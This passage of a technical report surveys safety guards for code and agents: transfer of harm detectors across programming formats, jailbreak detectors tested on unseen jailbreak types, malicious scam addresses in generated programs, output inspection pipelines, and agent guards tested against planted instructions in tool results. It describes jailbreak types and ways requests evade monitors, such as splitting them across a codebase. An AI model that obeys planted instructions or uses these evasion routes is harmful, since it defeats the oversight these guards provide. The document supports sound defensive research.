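For Python this is (40 − 13) / (40 − 10) = 27/30, or 90%. The average over the five formats is 69%, which hides the poor result for logic.

The 90% for Python depends on JavaScript being in the training data. To measure transfer to code in general, the developer has to leave Python, JavaScript and SQL out of the training data together. If a guard trained only on JSON and logic misses 28% of the Python requests, then (40 − 28) / 30, or 40%, of the gain carries over.

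A guard trained on the same number of extra prose requests shows how much of the gain comes from more data alone. If it misses 54% of the logic requests, down from 60%, the other four formats account for only 2 of the 8 points gained. The share of the gain that carries over then falls to (54 − 52) / (54 − 20), or 6%. The guard trained on four formats should also get as many examples in total as the guard trained on five.

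The share is imprecise when the original gain is small. In the JSON row, the guard misses 60 requests before retraining, 18 after training on all five formats and 27 when JSON is held out. Suppose the held-out guard misses 15 requests that the fully trained one catches, and catches 6 that it misses. The net loss is 9 requests, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(21 − 9²/300) = 8.9.

Even if the original gain of 42 requests were exact, anywhere from 57% to almost 100% of it could carry over. Results also vary between training runs, so the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds.

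As in any paired test, the held-out format needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The table matches false-alarm rates within each format, but a deployed guard would use a threshold that its developer chose using familiar formats.

Pham and colleagues found that such a threshold can transfer badly. They chose a confidence cutoff that would accept at least 80% of their guard's predictions on familiar data, and let the guard decide a case automatically only above that cutoff. On three new benchmarks, the cutoff accepted only 34% to 42% of predictions from a version without special calibration. They then added a training penalty for confidence that differed too much from the guard's average accuracy on other versions of the same case, and the cutoff accepted 73% to 78%.

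The developer also has to search the held-out data for text that appears in the training data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports transfer between four datasets in all 12 directions, but in two of those directions the training and test data shared prompts. Across the other 10, its detector scored an average of 1.9 percentage points higher than a simpler classifier and beat it in 7. Guards also differ in how much they depend on familiar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Granite Guardian lost only about 6 points on newly written prompts, far less than Qwen3Guard.

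### Evidence from code and encodings

No published study appears to have trained a guard on harmful requests in one programming language and tested it on another. The closest experiment tests transfer from English prose to Python.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using only English prose for this experiment. They tested it on harmful and harmless text placed in three Python templates, which store the text as a list, a stack or a string. Accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing on a balanced test, but rose to close to 100% after fewer than five examples in the new formats.

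This suggests that the activations already held the necessary information and the classifier needed only a small adjustment to use it. But the harmful items were instructions from AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments, so the classifier could have learned to tell instructions from comments instead of harmful from harmless. Using harmless instructions in the same templates would rule this out.

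The other guards in the comparison received examples in their prompts and improved much more slowly. Verma and colleagues left out guards that scored at least 90% without examples, because those guards had probably been trained on code attacks. Some existing guards can therefore handle these templates, but their scores are not evidence of transfer.

Researchers could also use the three templates to test the second level in the table above. They could adapt a classifier to the list template and then test it on the stack and string templates, which would show whether it had learned anything about Python beyond one layout.

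In another experiment, Verma and colleagues did hold out languages, training the classifier on 37 of 73, counting 20 encodings as languages. Average accuracy was 84.9% over all 73 and 81.9% over the unseen ones, which implies about 88% on the languages in training. The 6-point gap is modest, but five of the seven test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts, so the averages are a poor measure of false alarms. On the other two, accuracy in unseen languages was 71% to 73%. Encodings were also harder than natural languages, with an average accuracy of 73% compared with 86%.

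To choose which layer of the model to read, they calculated how similarly it represents a sentence and its translation:

U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs.

A developer could calculate the same score for prose and code. If the prose and Python versions of the same request have an average similarity of 0.80, and mismatched versions average 0.55, the score is 0.25. A score near zero would mean that the model's representation of a Python request is no closer to the prose version of that request than to other prose requests, so transfer would be unlikely. Verma and colleagues found much lower scores for encodings than for natural languages, which fits the lower accuracy on encodings.

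Other studies suggest that transfer to new encodings is easier when the monitored model can read them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) held out some ciphers and whole cipher families for testing, and reports over 99% detection accuracy for classifiers that read the activations of models fine-tuned to use ciphers. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), the underlying model was fine-tuned on ciphers, and a similar classifier then reached an AUROC of 98.85% on them without being retrained (AUROC is the probability that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one). A separate guard that cannot read the cipher lacks this advantage.

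The choice of test prompts can affect how well a detector appears to carry over between natural languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a detector that compares each prompt with a stored set of English attacks. On a benchmark of standard jailbreak templates, its AUROC was 0.993 in English and 0.847 to 0.884 in translation. On a more varied benchmark, it caught only 3.3% to 6.4% of unsafe prompts in any language when false alarms were tightly limited. Comparing languages on the varied benchmark would show little loss, but only because the detector already missed most unsafe prompts in English.

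### Training on several versions of the same request

UniGuard is the best evidence that the training method affects transfer. Pham and colleagues wrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs, then used them to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model.

On ATBench, a set of agent logs in an unfamiliar layout, the guard's F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4. F1 may overstate the improvement because it does not show how many safe logs the guard flagged. The original guard flagged very few logs of any kind, and a guard that flags every log scores 66.7 on a benchmark where half the logs are unsafe.

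Pham and colleagues also removed each type of training data in turn. Without logs of single agents, F1 on ATBench was 62.4, so about 93% of the gain survived:

(62.35 − 9.83) / (66.40 − 9.83) = 0.93.

The training data still included logs of several agents, which probably supplied much of what the removed logs would have provided, just as JavaScript examples might make up for missing Python ones. Removing both kinds of log would be a harder test.

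The training method had a larger effect than any single type of data. UniGuard uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the guard for representing versions of the same case similarly. For a request i and another version p of it, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ)],

where s is the similarity of two representations, the sum covers p and the other items being compared, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. Suppose the loaf request in prose has a similarity of 0.6 both to its own Python version and to one unrelated request. The loss is 0.69. If the similarity to its own version rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.01.

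Without the contrastive loss, F1 on ATBench fell to 42.6 with the same training data. A paired training set for code already contains the matching versions that this loss needs, so a developer could add it without writing more examples. Its effect on programming languages is untested.

### Detectors tested on unseen jailbreaks

Researchers have used the leave-one-out method more often for jailbreak types than for formats. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. With random splits, it missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 runs. They then removed all the prompts labeled as one type from training and tested on those:

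| Jailbreak type left out | Missed |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

The miss rates are low, but three of the five types belong to one group, in which the prompt claims special privileges for the model. When one of these three was left out of the training data, the other two were still in it. Ethical appeals were the most unusual type and had the highest miss rate, which Hawkins and colleagues take as a sign that more distinctive jailbreaks are harder to detect. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one type with only 10 hand-labeled examples.

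Some prompts of the type meant to be left out may also have stayed in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues labeled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so they probably mislabeled some prompts.

The harmless prompts were easier to classify because they came from the same collection in training and testing. A detector can do well in such a test by recognising the familiar harmless prompts and flagging everything else. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) similarly held out whole attack families but split harmless prompts at random. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from unseen families with no false alarms.

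Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, studied how well detectors catch jailbreaks that appear after the detectors are trained. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They compared two remedies. One is a detector that retrains every week on its own labels. The other, active monitoring, looks at what a prompt makes a model do:

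1. Check whether the assistant's answer is harmful. If not, stop.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text and send them to a test model.
4. Flag the original prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

The retrained detector performed better on the 2023 jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 0.2% of them, while active monitoring missed 4.1% of those that produced harmful answers and 18.5% of all attempts. The order reversed on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset:

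| Unseen attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 59% | 12% |

Active monitoring caught between four and five times as many. Piet and colleagues built the test's 2,800 prompts by combining only 56 attack texts with 50 requests, so the results are less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

Neither study shows whether a guard trained on harmful requests written in Python can detect those written in SQL. Hawkins and colleagues used jailbreaks written in English prose. One type resembles code because it asks the model to execute a program, but it had two labeled examples and they left it out of the test. Piet and colleagues did not test programming languages either. Both studies also test jailbreak detectors rather than harm detectors.

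Active monitoring could probably handle a Python wrapper with a separate request inside, because a program can replace the request and leave the wrapper unchanged. A logical formula has no separate wrapper, since the whole formula expresses the request. The method also needs a model's answer before it can flag anything, so it helps developers discover new formats but cannot replace an input guard.

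### Updating a guard after release

When a guard's gains don't carry over to a new format, the developer can update the guard after that format appears. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues, proposed generating many variants of a newly observed jailbreak and using them to improve the defense. Work in 2025 automated more of this process, including discovering new attacks and labeling training data.

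Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector each week on its own labels, using no human labels after the first month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, matching a detector retrained on correct labels, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. With only one week of initial data, self-labeling caught 97.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for correct labels. Self-labeling works when attacks change gradually, because the detector still labels most new ones correctly. It could do much worse after a sudden switch to an unfamiliar format. If a guard labels most harmful SQL as safe, retraining on its own labels would reinforce the mistake.

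AdaptiveGuard therefore tries to detect unfamiliar inputs first. Yang and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts in prose. For each new prompt, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the vector that represents the prompt, μ is the average vector for one class, and Σ describes how the training vectors vary. Dividing by this variation gives a difference more weight where the training prompts vary little. For example, if a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a prompt with a value of 16 is at a distance of 3. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training prompts.

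This step detected about 95% of 1,050 disguised prompts in a test with ten attack types, including Base64 and the Code Chameleon wrapper. Its precision was 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

Some of the test attacks may have been familiar to the detector. Its training also included 17,176 jailbreaks from a public dataset, JailBreakV-28k, as examples of inputs that should look unusual. Yang and colleagues do not break these down by attack type or report removing any that matched the test attacks. If the dataset contained the same role-play templates, for example, the detector had already been trained on them. A cleaner test would exclude each attack type from these training examples before testing on it.

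Prompt length may also have helped the detector. All the safe and unsafe training prompts had fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are much longer. A developer's ordinary Python function would often exceed 100 characters too, so the detector might flag it as unfamiliar.

AdaptiveGuard then updates an adapter with one flagged prompt at a time. For each attack, Yang and colleagues used about 50 prompts for updates and 50 others for testing. AdaptiveGuard reached its best catch rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), compared with a median of 4 for Llama Guard. Its F1 on the earlier prose prompts stayed at about 85% with the adapter, but was 80% when they fine-tuned all the weights instead.

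Two examples are probably too few to teach a small model to understand a new code format. As with DecipherGuard's adapter, every training prompt in the new formats was harmful and the test included no harmless prompts, so the guard may have learned only to flag the format. Base64 took longer to learn than the role-play templates, perhaps because encoded prompts share fewer recognisable pieces.

Yang and colleagues also updated one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught every test prompt. They describe testing each attack with the guard updated on it, so the result does not show how well the final guard still caught the earlier attacks. Testing the guard on each attack just before first updating it on that attack would have measured transfer from the previous ones with almost no extra work.

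In deployment, an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. If the software labels every unfamiliar prompt as unsafe and trains the guard on those labels, the guard could start blocking SQL after the first few developers paste it into an assistant. People or a more capable model should therefore check the labels before each update.

Once someone has identified a new format, the developer can supplement the flagged prompts by using a fixed program to rewrite existing harmful and harmless requests in that format. This produces a balanced training set even if only one attack has appeared. The developer then needs to test the updated guard on prose and on all the earlier formats.

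### A test of transfer between programming languages

The missing experiment would need an open harm detector, such as Qwen3Guard, and separate sets of training and test requests. Each request would be written in Python, JavaScript, SQL, JSON and logical notation, then checked in the same way as the paired test set described earlier.

The developer would then train these versions of the guard, using the same total number of examples for each:

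| Training data added to the original prose | Versions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More prose | 1 | The effect of extra data |
| All five formats | 1 | The gain on familiar formats |
| Four of the five formats | 5 | Transfer to one missing format |
| JSON and logic | 1 | Transfer to code in general |
| One programming language | 3 | Transfer between pairs of languages |

Training on one language at a time matters because transfer between languages may be uneven. For example, training on Python might help a guard do well on SQL, but not the other way around. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that existing guards treat Python and shell versions of the same agent action differently.

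With three random seeds, the 11 versions require 33 training runs. If each takes eight hours on two graphics processors, as the smaller HaloGuard model did, the experiment takes 11 days. A smaller training set would make it faster.

Using two templates per language and keeping one of them out of training would separate the effect of a new template from the effect of a new language. Suppose a guard trained on one Python template misses 10% of new harmful requests in that template, 25% in a second Python template and 27% in JavaScript. Most of the increase then comes from the change of template, so adding more Python templates to the training data might help more than adding JavaScript.

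The test should also include pairs of requests that use nearly the same words but have different meanings. In the loaf example, `exclude=["milk"]` and `include=["milk"]` differ only in the field name, and a single negation sign can reverse the meaning of a formula. Without such pairs, a guard trained on Python could do well on JavaScript just by recognizing English words that appear in the names and strings of both. Such a guard would fail on code with uninformative names, even in a language it had seen in training.

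## Detecting harmful content in code and structured data that a model produces

A developer can ask for a program in one plain sentence and receive several hundred lines of code, so an output guard may have to judge code even when the request was in prose. That code can be harmful in four ways, and each needs a different detector:

| Problem in the output | Mild stand-in | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|
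| Harmful prose in a comment, string or data field | A comment that contains a complete bread recipe | Harm detector, run on the extracted text |
| Hateful names or biased logic | A variable with a rude name, or a program that prices a loaf by the customer's nationality | Harm detector for the names, and a model that can follow code for the logic |
| Malicious function | A recipe app that secretly sends the user's contacts to a stranger | A model that can follow code, plus a lookup of the addresses the program contacts |
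| Insecure code | A recipe search that lets any visitor read the whole database | Static analysis, tests and code review |

An operator will usually want to withhold a malicious program but repair an insecure one, so a single "unsafe" label for both is of little use.

### Malicious addresses in generated programs

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a trading script that ChatGPT had written. The script sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent website posing as a trading service. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ordinary programming requests lead to such code. The study collected 28,570 working pages from lists of known scam sites and used language models to write developer requests that each page might seem to answer. Four models, in some cases the same ones that had written the requests, then wrote programs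 for about 265,000 of them. On average, 4.2% of the programs contained a web address that at least one of three detection services listed as malicious.

All four models had produced a program with a malicious address for 1,377 requests. These are the developer requests that also appear in Young and Moody's larger prompt bank. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues sent them to seven newer models, which produced such programs for between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek-Chat v3.1) of the requests. Developers would see much lower rates in normal use, because the test contains only requests that had already caused failures.

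Three guards then read the requests and the malicious programs:

| Guard | Requests flagged | Malicious programs flagged | Flagged when the guard read both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 9 of 1,377 (0.7%) | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 (0.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88 of 1,377 (6.4%) | 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0 of 1,377 | 8 of 3,441 (0.2%) | – |

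NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught between 0% and 0.7% of each model's malicious programs. Its published counts cover 11 fewer programs than those for the other two guards, but this doesn't change the result.

Llama Guard's 8.4% may overstate how much harmful content it detected. It flagged almost as large a share of the requests, so topics such as cryptocurrency trading may have triggered the flags. A comparison with harmless programs would show whether they did. Of the 8,705 programs that the seven models completed, 5,264 are candidates because they contained no address that the detection services listed.

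Better reading of code would not solve most of this problem. Here is a program that orders a loaf:

```python
requests.post("https://orders.example/loaf", json={"item": "white loaf"})
```

Even a perfect analysis of the Python code would show only that the program sends an order to this address, not whether the address belongs to a legitimate business or a scammer. The Nemotron guard's policy covered this kind of harm, because Chen and colleagues had added "Use of scam API/website" to its list of forbidden categories. But the guard never used that category, and labeled all eight of the programs it caught as criminal planning. It lacked information about which sites are fraudulent, and training can't provide that information for sites registered afterwards.

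Some programs do contain a visible warning sign. The script from 2024 put a wallet's private key into a web request. This is a serious security violation whoever owns the web address, so a guard that can follow code could flag it without knowing anything about the site.

A more direct remedy is to extract every address from a program and look it up before the user receives the code. Chen and colleagues consider this step necessary and knew of no production model that included it. Their data cannot be used to measure how well it would work, because the same lookup services supplied the test labels, so they would catch every malicious program in the test. Blocklists also lag behind new scams. One major blocklist added 62 malicious domains only after Chen and colleagues had found them in the audit and reported them.

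Asking the model to check the addresses itself helps less. When GPT-4o could search the web and was told to verify each address, the share of requests that led to a malicious program fell from 50% to 29%.

### Biased code and insecure code

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on examples from eight fields, including code generation. They extracted rules from published policies and security standards, then had language models write examples that break each rule and harmless examples on the same topic. The code examples cover insecure code and biased code, such as programs that treat groups of people unfairly.

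The next table gives the percentage of harmful examples that each guard caught, then the percentage of harmless examples it flagged. Each guard read either the user's prompt alone or the prompt with the model's response.

| Guard | Biased code, prompt alone | Biased code, prompt and response | Insecure code, prompt alone | Insecure code, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.1 / 12.3 | 87.9 / 11.7 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 13.9 / 0 |
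| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 87.9 / 8.5 | 89.8 / 10.8 | 19.6 / 1.1 | 27.3 / 1.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 78.4 / 12.9 | 74.8 / 10.4 | 43.3 / 6.5 | 21.8 / 5.2 |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 65.3 / 1.9 | 75.4 / 3.2 | 27.3 / 1.4 | 35.7 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 28.6 / 0 | 43.2 / 0.2 | 30.8 / 0.8 | 29.7 / 2.5 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 27.3 / 0 | 19.7 / 0 | 31.3 / 27.5 | 71.1 / 60.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | 19.3 / 0 | – | 56.4 / 28.3 |
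| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 9.7 / 0.2 | – | 2.7 / 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

WildGuard caught about 88% of the biased examples but only 11% to 14% of the insecure ones. It caught 79.8% of requests for malware in another part of the same benchmark, so it was not generally weak on security topics. OpenAI's moderation service caught 64.3% of the malware requests but none of the biased or insecure examples that included responses.

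The detectors' policies probably explain much of this difference. A request for malware states a harmful purpose, while an insecure program may be a flawed answer to a harmless request. Most harm detectors have categories for crime, violence or hate but none for poor security practice. WildGuard arguably follows its policy when it passes a badly written database query, but an operator who expected protection from insecure code would get very little.

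Azure's zeros on insecure code can be excused for the same reason, since insecure code falls outside its four harm categories. Its near-zero recall on biased code is harder to excuse, because Microsoft's full name for the hate category is "hate and fairness", which could plausibly cover a program that treats people unfairly because of their ethnicity. Whether it does depends on how Microsoft applies the category to programs that discriminate without containing abusive language.

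Bedrock had the highest catch rate on insecure code with responses, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless examples. Youden's index, which is the catch rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.11 for Bedrock and 0.33 for the larger Granite Guardian, which caught half as many insecure examples. Kang and colleagues tested Bedrock before AWS announced its support for code in November 2025, so the current version may perform differently.

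Adding the response did not consistently improve detection. With it, the GPT-4o judge caught 15 percentage points more of the biased code, but the smaller Granite Guardian caught 22 points less of the insecure code. These results are also weak evidence of the effect of format, because the benchmark does not include the same harmful content in plain prose.

### Offensive names and comments

Names and comments in code are for people to read and usually don't affect what a program does. The Linux kernel, for example, long contained a helper function called `d_genocide`, which its developers renamed in version 6.19. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, tested whether models would add offensive language to ordinary Java programs on request. They used 100 offensive words and phrases from 13 categories of harm, and 32 kinds of edit that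 can introduce new wording, such as renaming a variable. In a separate task, they asked the models to insert the same words and phrases as comments.

The test measured the models' own restraint, without a separate guard. Four of the five models specialise in code and have about 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o mini. The table averages their results:

| Outcome | Names and similar edits | Comments |
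|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording in the code, no warning | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Offensive wording in the code, with a warning | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| No offensive wording, with a warning | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| No offensive wording and no warning | 26.0% | 11.2% |

The models produced offensive names about as often as offensive comments. They refused with a warning almost three times as often for comments, but many of the edits to names failed for other reasons, such as the model explaining the program instead of changing it. Comparing only refusals would therefore exaggerate the difference between names and comments.

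Multi-word phrases got through more often than single words (73.2% compared with 64.1%). Java programmers usually join the words of a name, as in `whiteLoaf`, which may make a phrase harder to recognise. The phrases may also have been milder. Some were names of harm categories, while Tan and colleagues had picked many of the single words for being extremely offensive. Testing the same phrases with and without spaces would separate the two explanations.

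The researchers then added a moderation step to one model, Qwen2.5-coder. Before editing the code, the model could send a suspicious word to a tool, which queried the same model separately about whether the word was harmful. If the model did not use the tool, the software tried again, up to three times in all. Cases where the model produced an offensive name without a warning fell from 71.8% to 49.4%, and refusals with a warning rose from 5.9% to 34.5%. The paper's abstract describes the rise in refusals as an improvement of 484%, which is correct as a relative figure but does not show that about half the requests still succeeded. For comments, the check made almost no difference, with 49.3% getting through before and 49.8% after.

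In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) took standard Python exercises and added an instruction to rename a parameter to an offensive word. They tested a prompt that makes the model write down any harmful instruction and how it will neutralise it, then list what the function must do, before writing the code. On 820 exercises based on HumanEval, the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.4-mini's answers that were both correct and free of the offensive word from 20.6% to 89.5%. A short reminder to think about safety raised it to only 43.0%. The share of programs that worked stayed at about 95%, so the model could avoid the word without breaking the code.

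Part of that gain comes from an example in the prompt that shows how to handle a harmful renaming instruction, the kind the test contains. Without the example, the share was 70.5%. Every exercise included an offensive word, so the result does not show how often the model would reject an acceptable name, such as `killChild` in software that stops processes. A separate guard would therefore be safer if it suggested a different name instead of blocking the whole program.

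### What static analysis can and cannot detect

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Meta's Code Shield applies it to code that a language model has generated, comparing the code with rules that describe known insecure patterns. For example, a rule could match this line from a recipe search:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM recipes WHERE item = '" + item + "'"
```

If a program joins a visitor's text directly to a database command, a visitor who types a quotation mark can change the command. This flaw is easy to describe in a rule because it is visible in the structure of the line of code. The same is true of outdated encryption functions and passwords written into the program.

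Other flaws depend on facts outside the code pattern. A function that deletes a customer's account may need to check the user's permission, but only someone who knows the application can say who should have it. Static analysis also cannot determine a program's purpose. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or ransomware, and both can use sound encryption. Rules for insecure code will miss harmful prose in a comment, discriminatory logic, and scam addresses, which look like any other address.

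Pattern rules can miss a lot, even for insecure code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested screening tools on vulnerable code that ten models had produced under attack. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flagged 21.4% of it, while Phi-3, a small language model acting as a judge, flagged 71.0%. The labels came from a group of automated detectors that included both tools, which slightly favors each of them. With the tool under test left out of the group, the figures fell to 20.7% and 67.9%. No person checked the labels, and the catch rates don't show how much sound code each tool would flag. Code Shield has its own rules, so its catch rate could be higher or lower than Bandit's.

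### An inspection procedure for outputs

Because no single detector covers all four problems, the software around an assistant should take an answer apart and send each part to a suitable check:

1. Separate the code blocks from the surrounding prose, and keep both. Markdown markers usually show where a block begins and ends, but the language label may be missing or wrong, so the software should try several parsers.
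2. Parse each block. If a JSON field contains a script, or a Python string contains JSON, extract and parse that too, up to a fixed depth.
3. Collect the comments, strings, data fields and names in their original order. Keep each field name with its value, and split joined names, so that `printWhiteLoaf` becomes "print white loaf".
4. Collect the web addresses and the names of any packages the program would install, and look them up.
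5. Give the collected text and the surrounding prose to a harm detector, along with the user's request.
6. Give the complete code and the request to a model that can follow code, and ask what the program does. Run a static analyser on the same code.
7. Record a separate verdict for harmful text, offensive names, harmful function and insecure code.

This harmless answer shows why text and function need separate checks:

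```python
# Mix 500 g flour, 320 ml water, 7 g yeast and 10 g salt.
notes = ["Let the dough rise for an hour.",
         "Bake for 35 minutes at 220 °C."]

def printWhiteLoaf():
    for note in notes:
        print(note)
```

The program only prints two lines, so a check of what it does would find nothing unusual. The collected text is a complete recipe, including the ingredients, which appear only in a comment that Python ignores. If the recipe were harmful instructions, the harm detector in step 5 would have a good chance of catching them, since they would read almost like ordinary prose. The detector should process the text as one passage, because each step may look harmless by itself.

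The collected text alone does not show what a program does. Without the loop and the `print` call, a reader could not tell whether the program displays the notes, deletes them or sends them to someone else.

The user's request supplies context that the code may lack. A script that copies all the files on a computer could be a backup or a theft, and the request may show which. The HarmBench grader, a model that decides whether an answer fulfils a harmful request, uses this context. Its instructions, reproduced in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), include the requested behavior along with the answer. For programming requests, the grader accepts only answers that contain relevant code, "not just comments or instructions".

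That rule suits step 6, which checks whether the code does what the request asked for. It would be a mistake in step 5, because a comment can contain the harmful instructions. A deployed guard also has only the user's actual prompt, in which the user may have hidden a harmful purpose or, as in the Scam2Prompt test, may have had none. An innocent request should therefore never override a bad result from the address lookup.

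Context can also cause false alarms. If an assistant refuses a harmful request, a guard that reads both the request and the refusal may block the refusal because the request is harmful. The developer should include refusals among the harmless test items and instruct the guard to judge only the answer.

The separate verdicts let the software match its response to the severity of the problem. It can withhold harmful instructions and malicious programs, suggest a replacement for an offensive variable name, and return insecure code to the model with a description of the flaw. If it blocked every answer flagged by any check, it would block more harmless answers than any single check would. Four independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless answers would together block 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of them.

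Nobody appears to have measured how well the whole procedure works. A developer could test steps 1 to 5 by placing the same harmful and harmless answers in plain prose, comments, strings and JSON fields, as in a paired test set for prompts. If these steps work, the miss rate on the collected text should be close to that on prose. Testing step 6 requires complete programs, both malicious and harmless. Young and Moody's malicious-code prompts could supply requests for the malicious ones.

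### Streaming, truncated code and long files

Many assistants show an answer while they are still writing it. A guard such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard can score the answer token by token, but a parser needs complete code, and an unfinished function is not valid Python. One solution is to hold back each comment, string or statement until it is complete, check its text and addresses, and then release it. Once the block ends, the software can run the full parser and check the whole function.

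The delay depends on how much output the software holds back for checking. If an assistant writes 50 tokens a second, waiting for a 20-token statement takes 0.4 seconds, while a 1,000-token program takes 20 seconds. Harmful instructions need an early check because they can do damage as soon as someone reads them. A malicious program usually does its damage when someone runs it, so the software could display the code as it arrives but disable the copy and run buttons until the final check has finished. This is weaker protection than withholding the code, since a user can still retype what is on the screen. If the assistant can run code itself, the final check has to finish before it does.

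Code can also be cut off when the model reaches its length limit. The parser will then reject the block, but the software can still collect every comment and string up to the break, including an unfinished string at the end. It should mark its verdict on what the program does as provisional, because the missing part may change that. If the user asks the model to continue, the guard should judge both parts together, because a harmful program could pass if each part looks harmless separately.

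Long files cause a similar problem for guards that read only 512 tokens at a time. The usual solution is to divide the file into overlapping windows. With an overlap of 128 tokens, each new window covers another 384, so a file of 10,000 tokens needs 26 windows. If the guard flagged 0.5% of harmless windows and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.995²⁶ = 12%

of harmless files of this length. Errors within one file are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer should still set the threshold on whole files rather than single windows.

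Checking output one window at a time works reasonably well for harmful text, which often appears in one place, but badly for programs that are harmful because of what they do. One part of a program may collect passwords and another, thousands of tokens later, may send them elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues saw attackers exploit the same weakness in prompts by spreading a request across the functions of a codebase.

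A parser can list what a program reads, changes, runs and contacts, with the line number of each action. This list is much shorter than the code, so a model can read it for the whole file, then look at the complete code around any suspicious combination of actions. The list will be incomplete if the program assembles a command or an address only when it runs. The parser should mark those places as unresolved instead of treating them as harmless.

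## Judging agent actions written as code or shell commands

An agent is an assistant that calls a tool, such as a calendar or a command line, reads the result and chooses the next call. Because a call can delete files or send money, a guard for an agent has to judge each call before it runs.

### What a guard for an agent reads

The guard usually receives the user's request, the definitions of the available tools, the history of earlier calls and results, and the proposed action. Suppose a user asks an agent to restock a bakery. The agent reads the stock list and proposes this:

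```
Thought: There is no flour left, so I will order some.
Action: order_item
Action Input: {"item": "flour", "kg": 25}
```

The "Thought" line is the agent's stated rationale. Many coding agents do nearly everything through one or two general tools that run Python or shell commands, so the same order would reach the guard inside a string:

```
Action: execute_python
Action Input: {"code": "order_item(item='flour', kg=25)"}

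Action: execute_bash
Action Input: {"command": "order_item --item flour --kg 25"}
```

All three versions order the same flour and should get the same label, but developers mostly train and test these guards on the first.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark TS-Bench by labeling single steps from existing agent tests. In the steps from AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, but a tool result may contain a planted instruction, and an action is unsafe if it follows that instruction. In the steps from AgentHarm, the user's own request may be harmful.

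Guards built for chat do badly on AgentDojo. Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of the unsafe actions and Llama Guard 3 caught 21.9%. GPT-4o caught all of them, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flag a harmless action because the history contains a planted instruction.

They therefore trained TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 2,200 steps with JSON calls. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the action is linked to a planted instruction, and whether the action is safe. Each correct judgment earned a third of the training reward. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained a 4-billion-parameter guard for the same task.

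### Rewriting only the action

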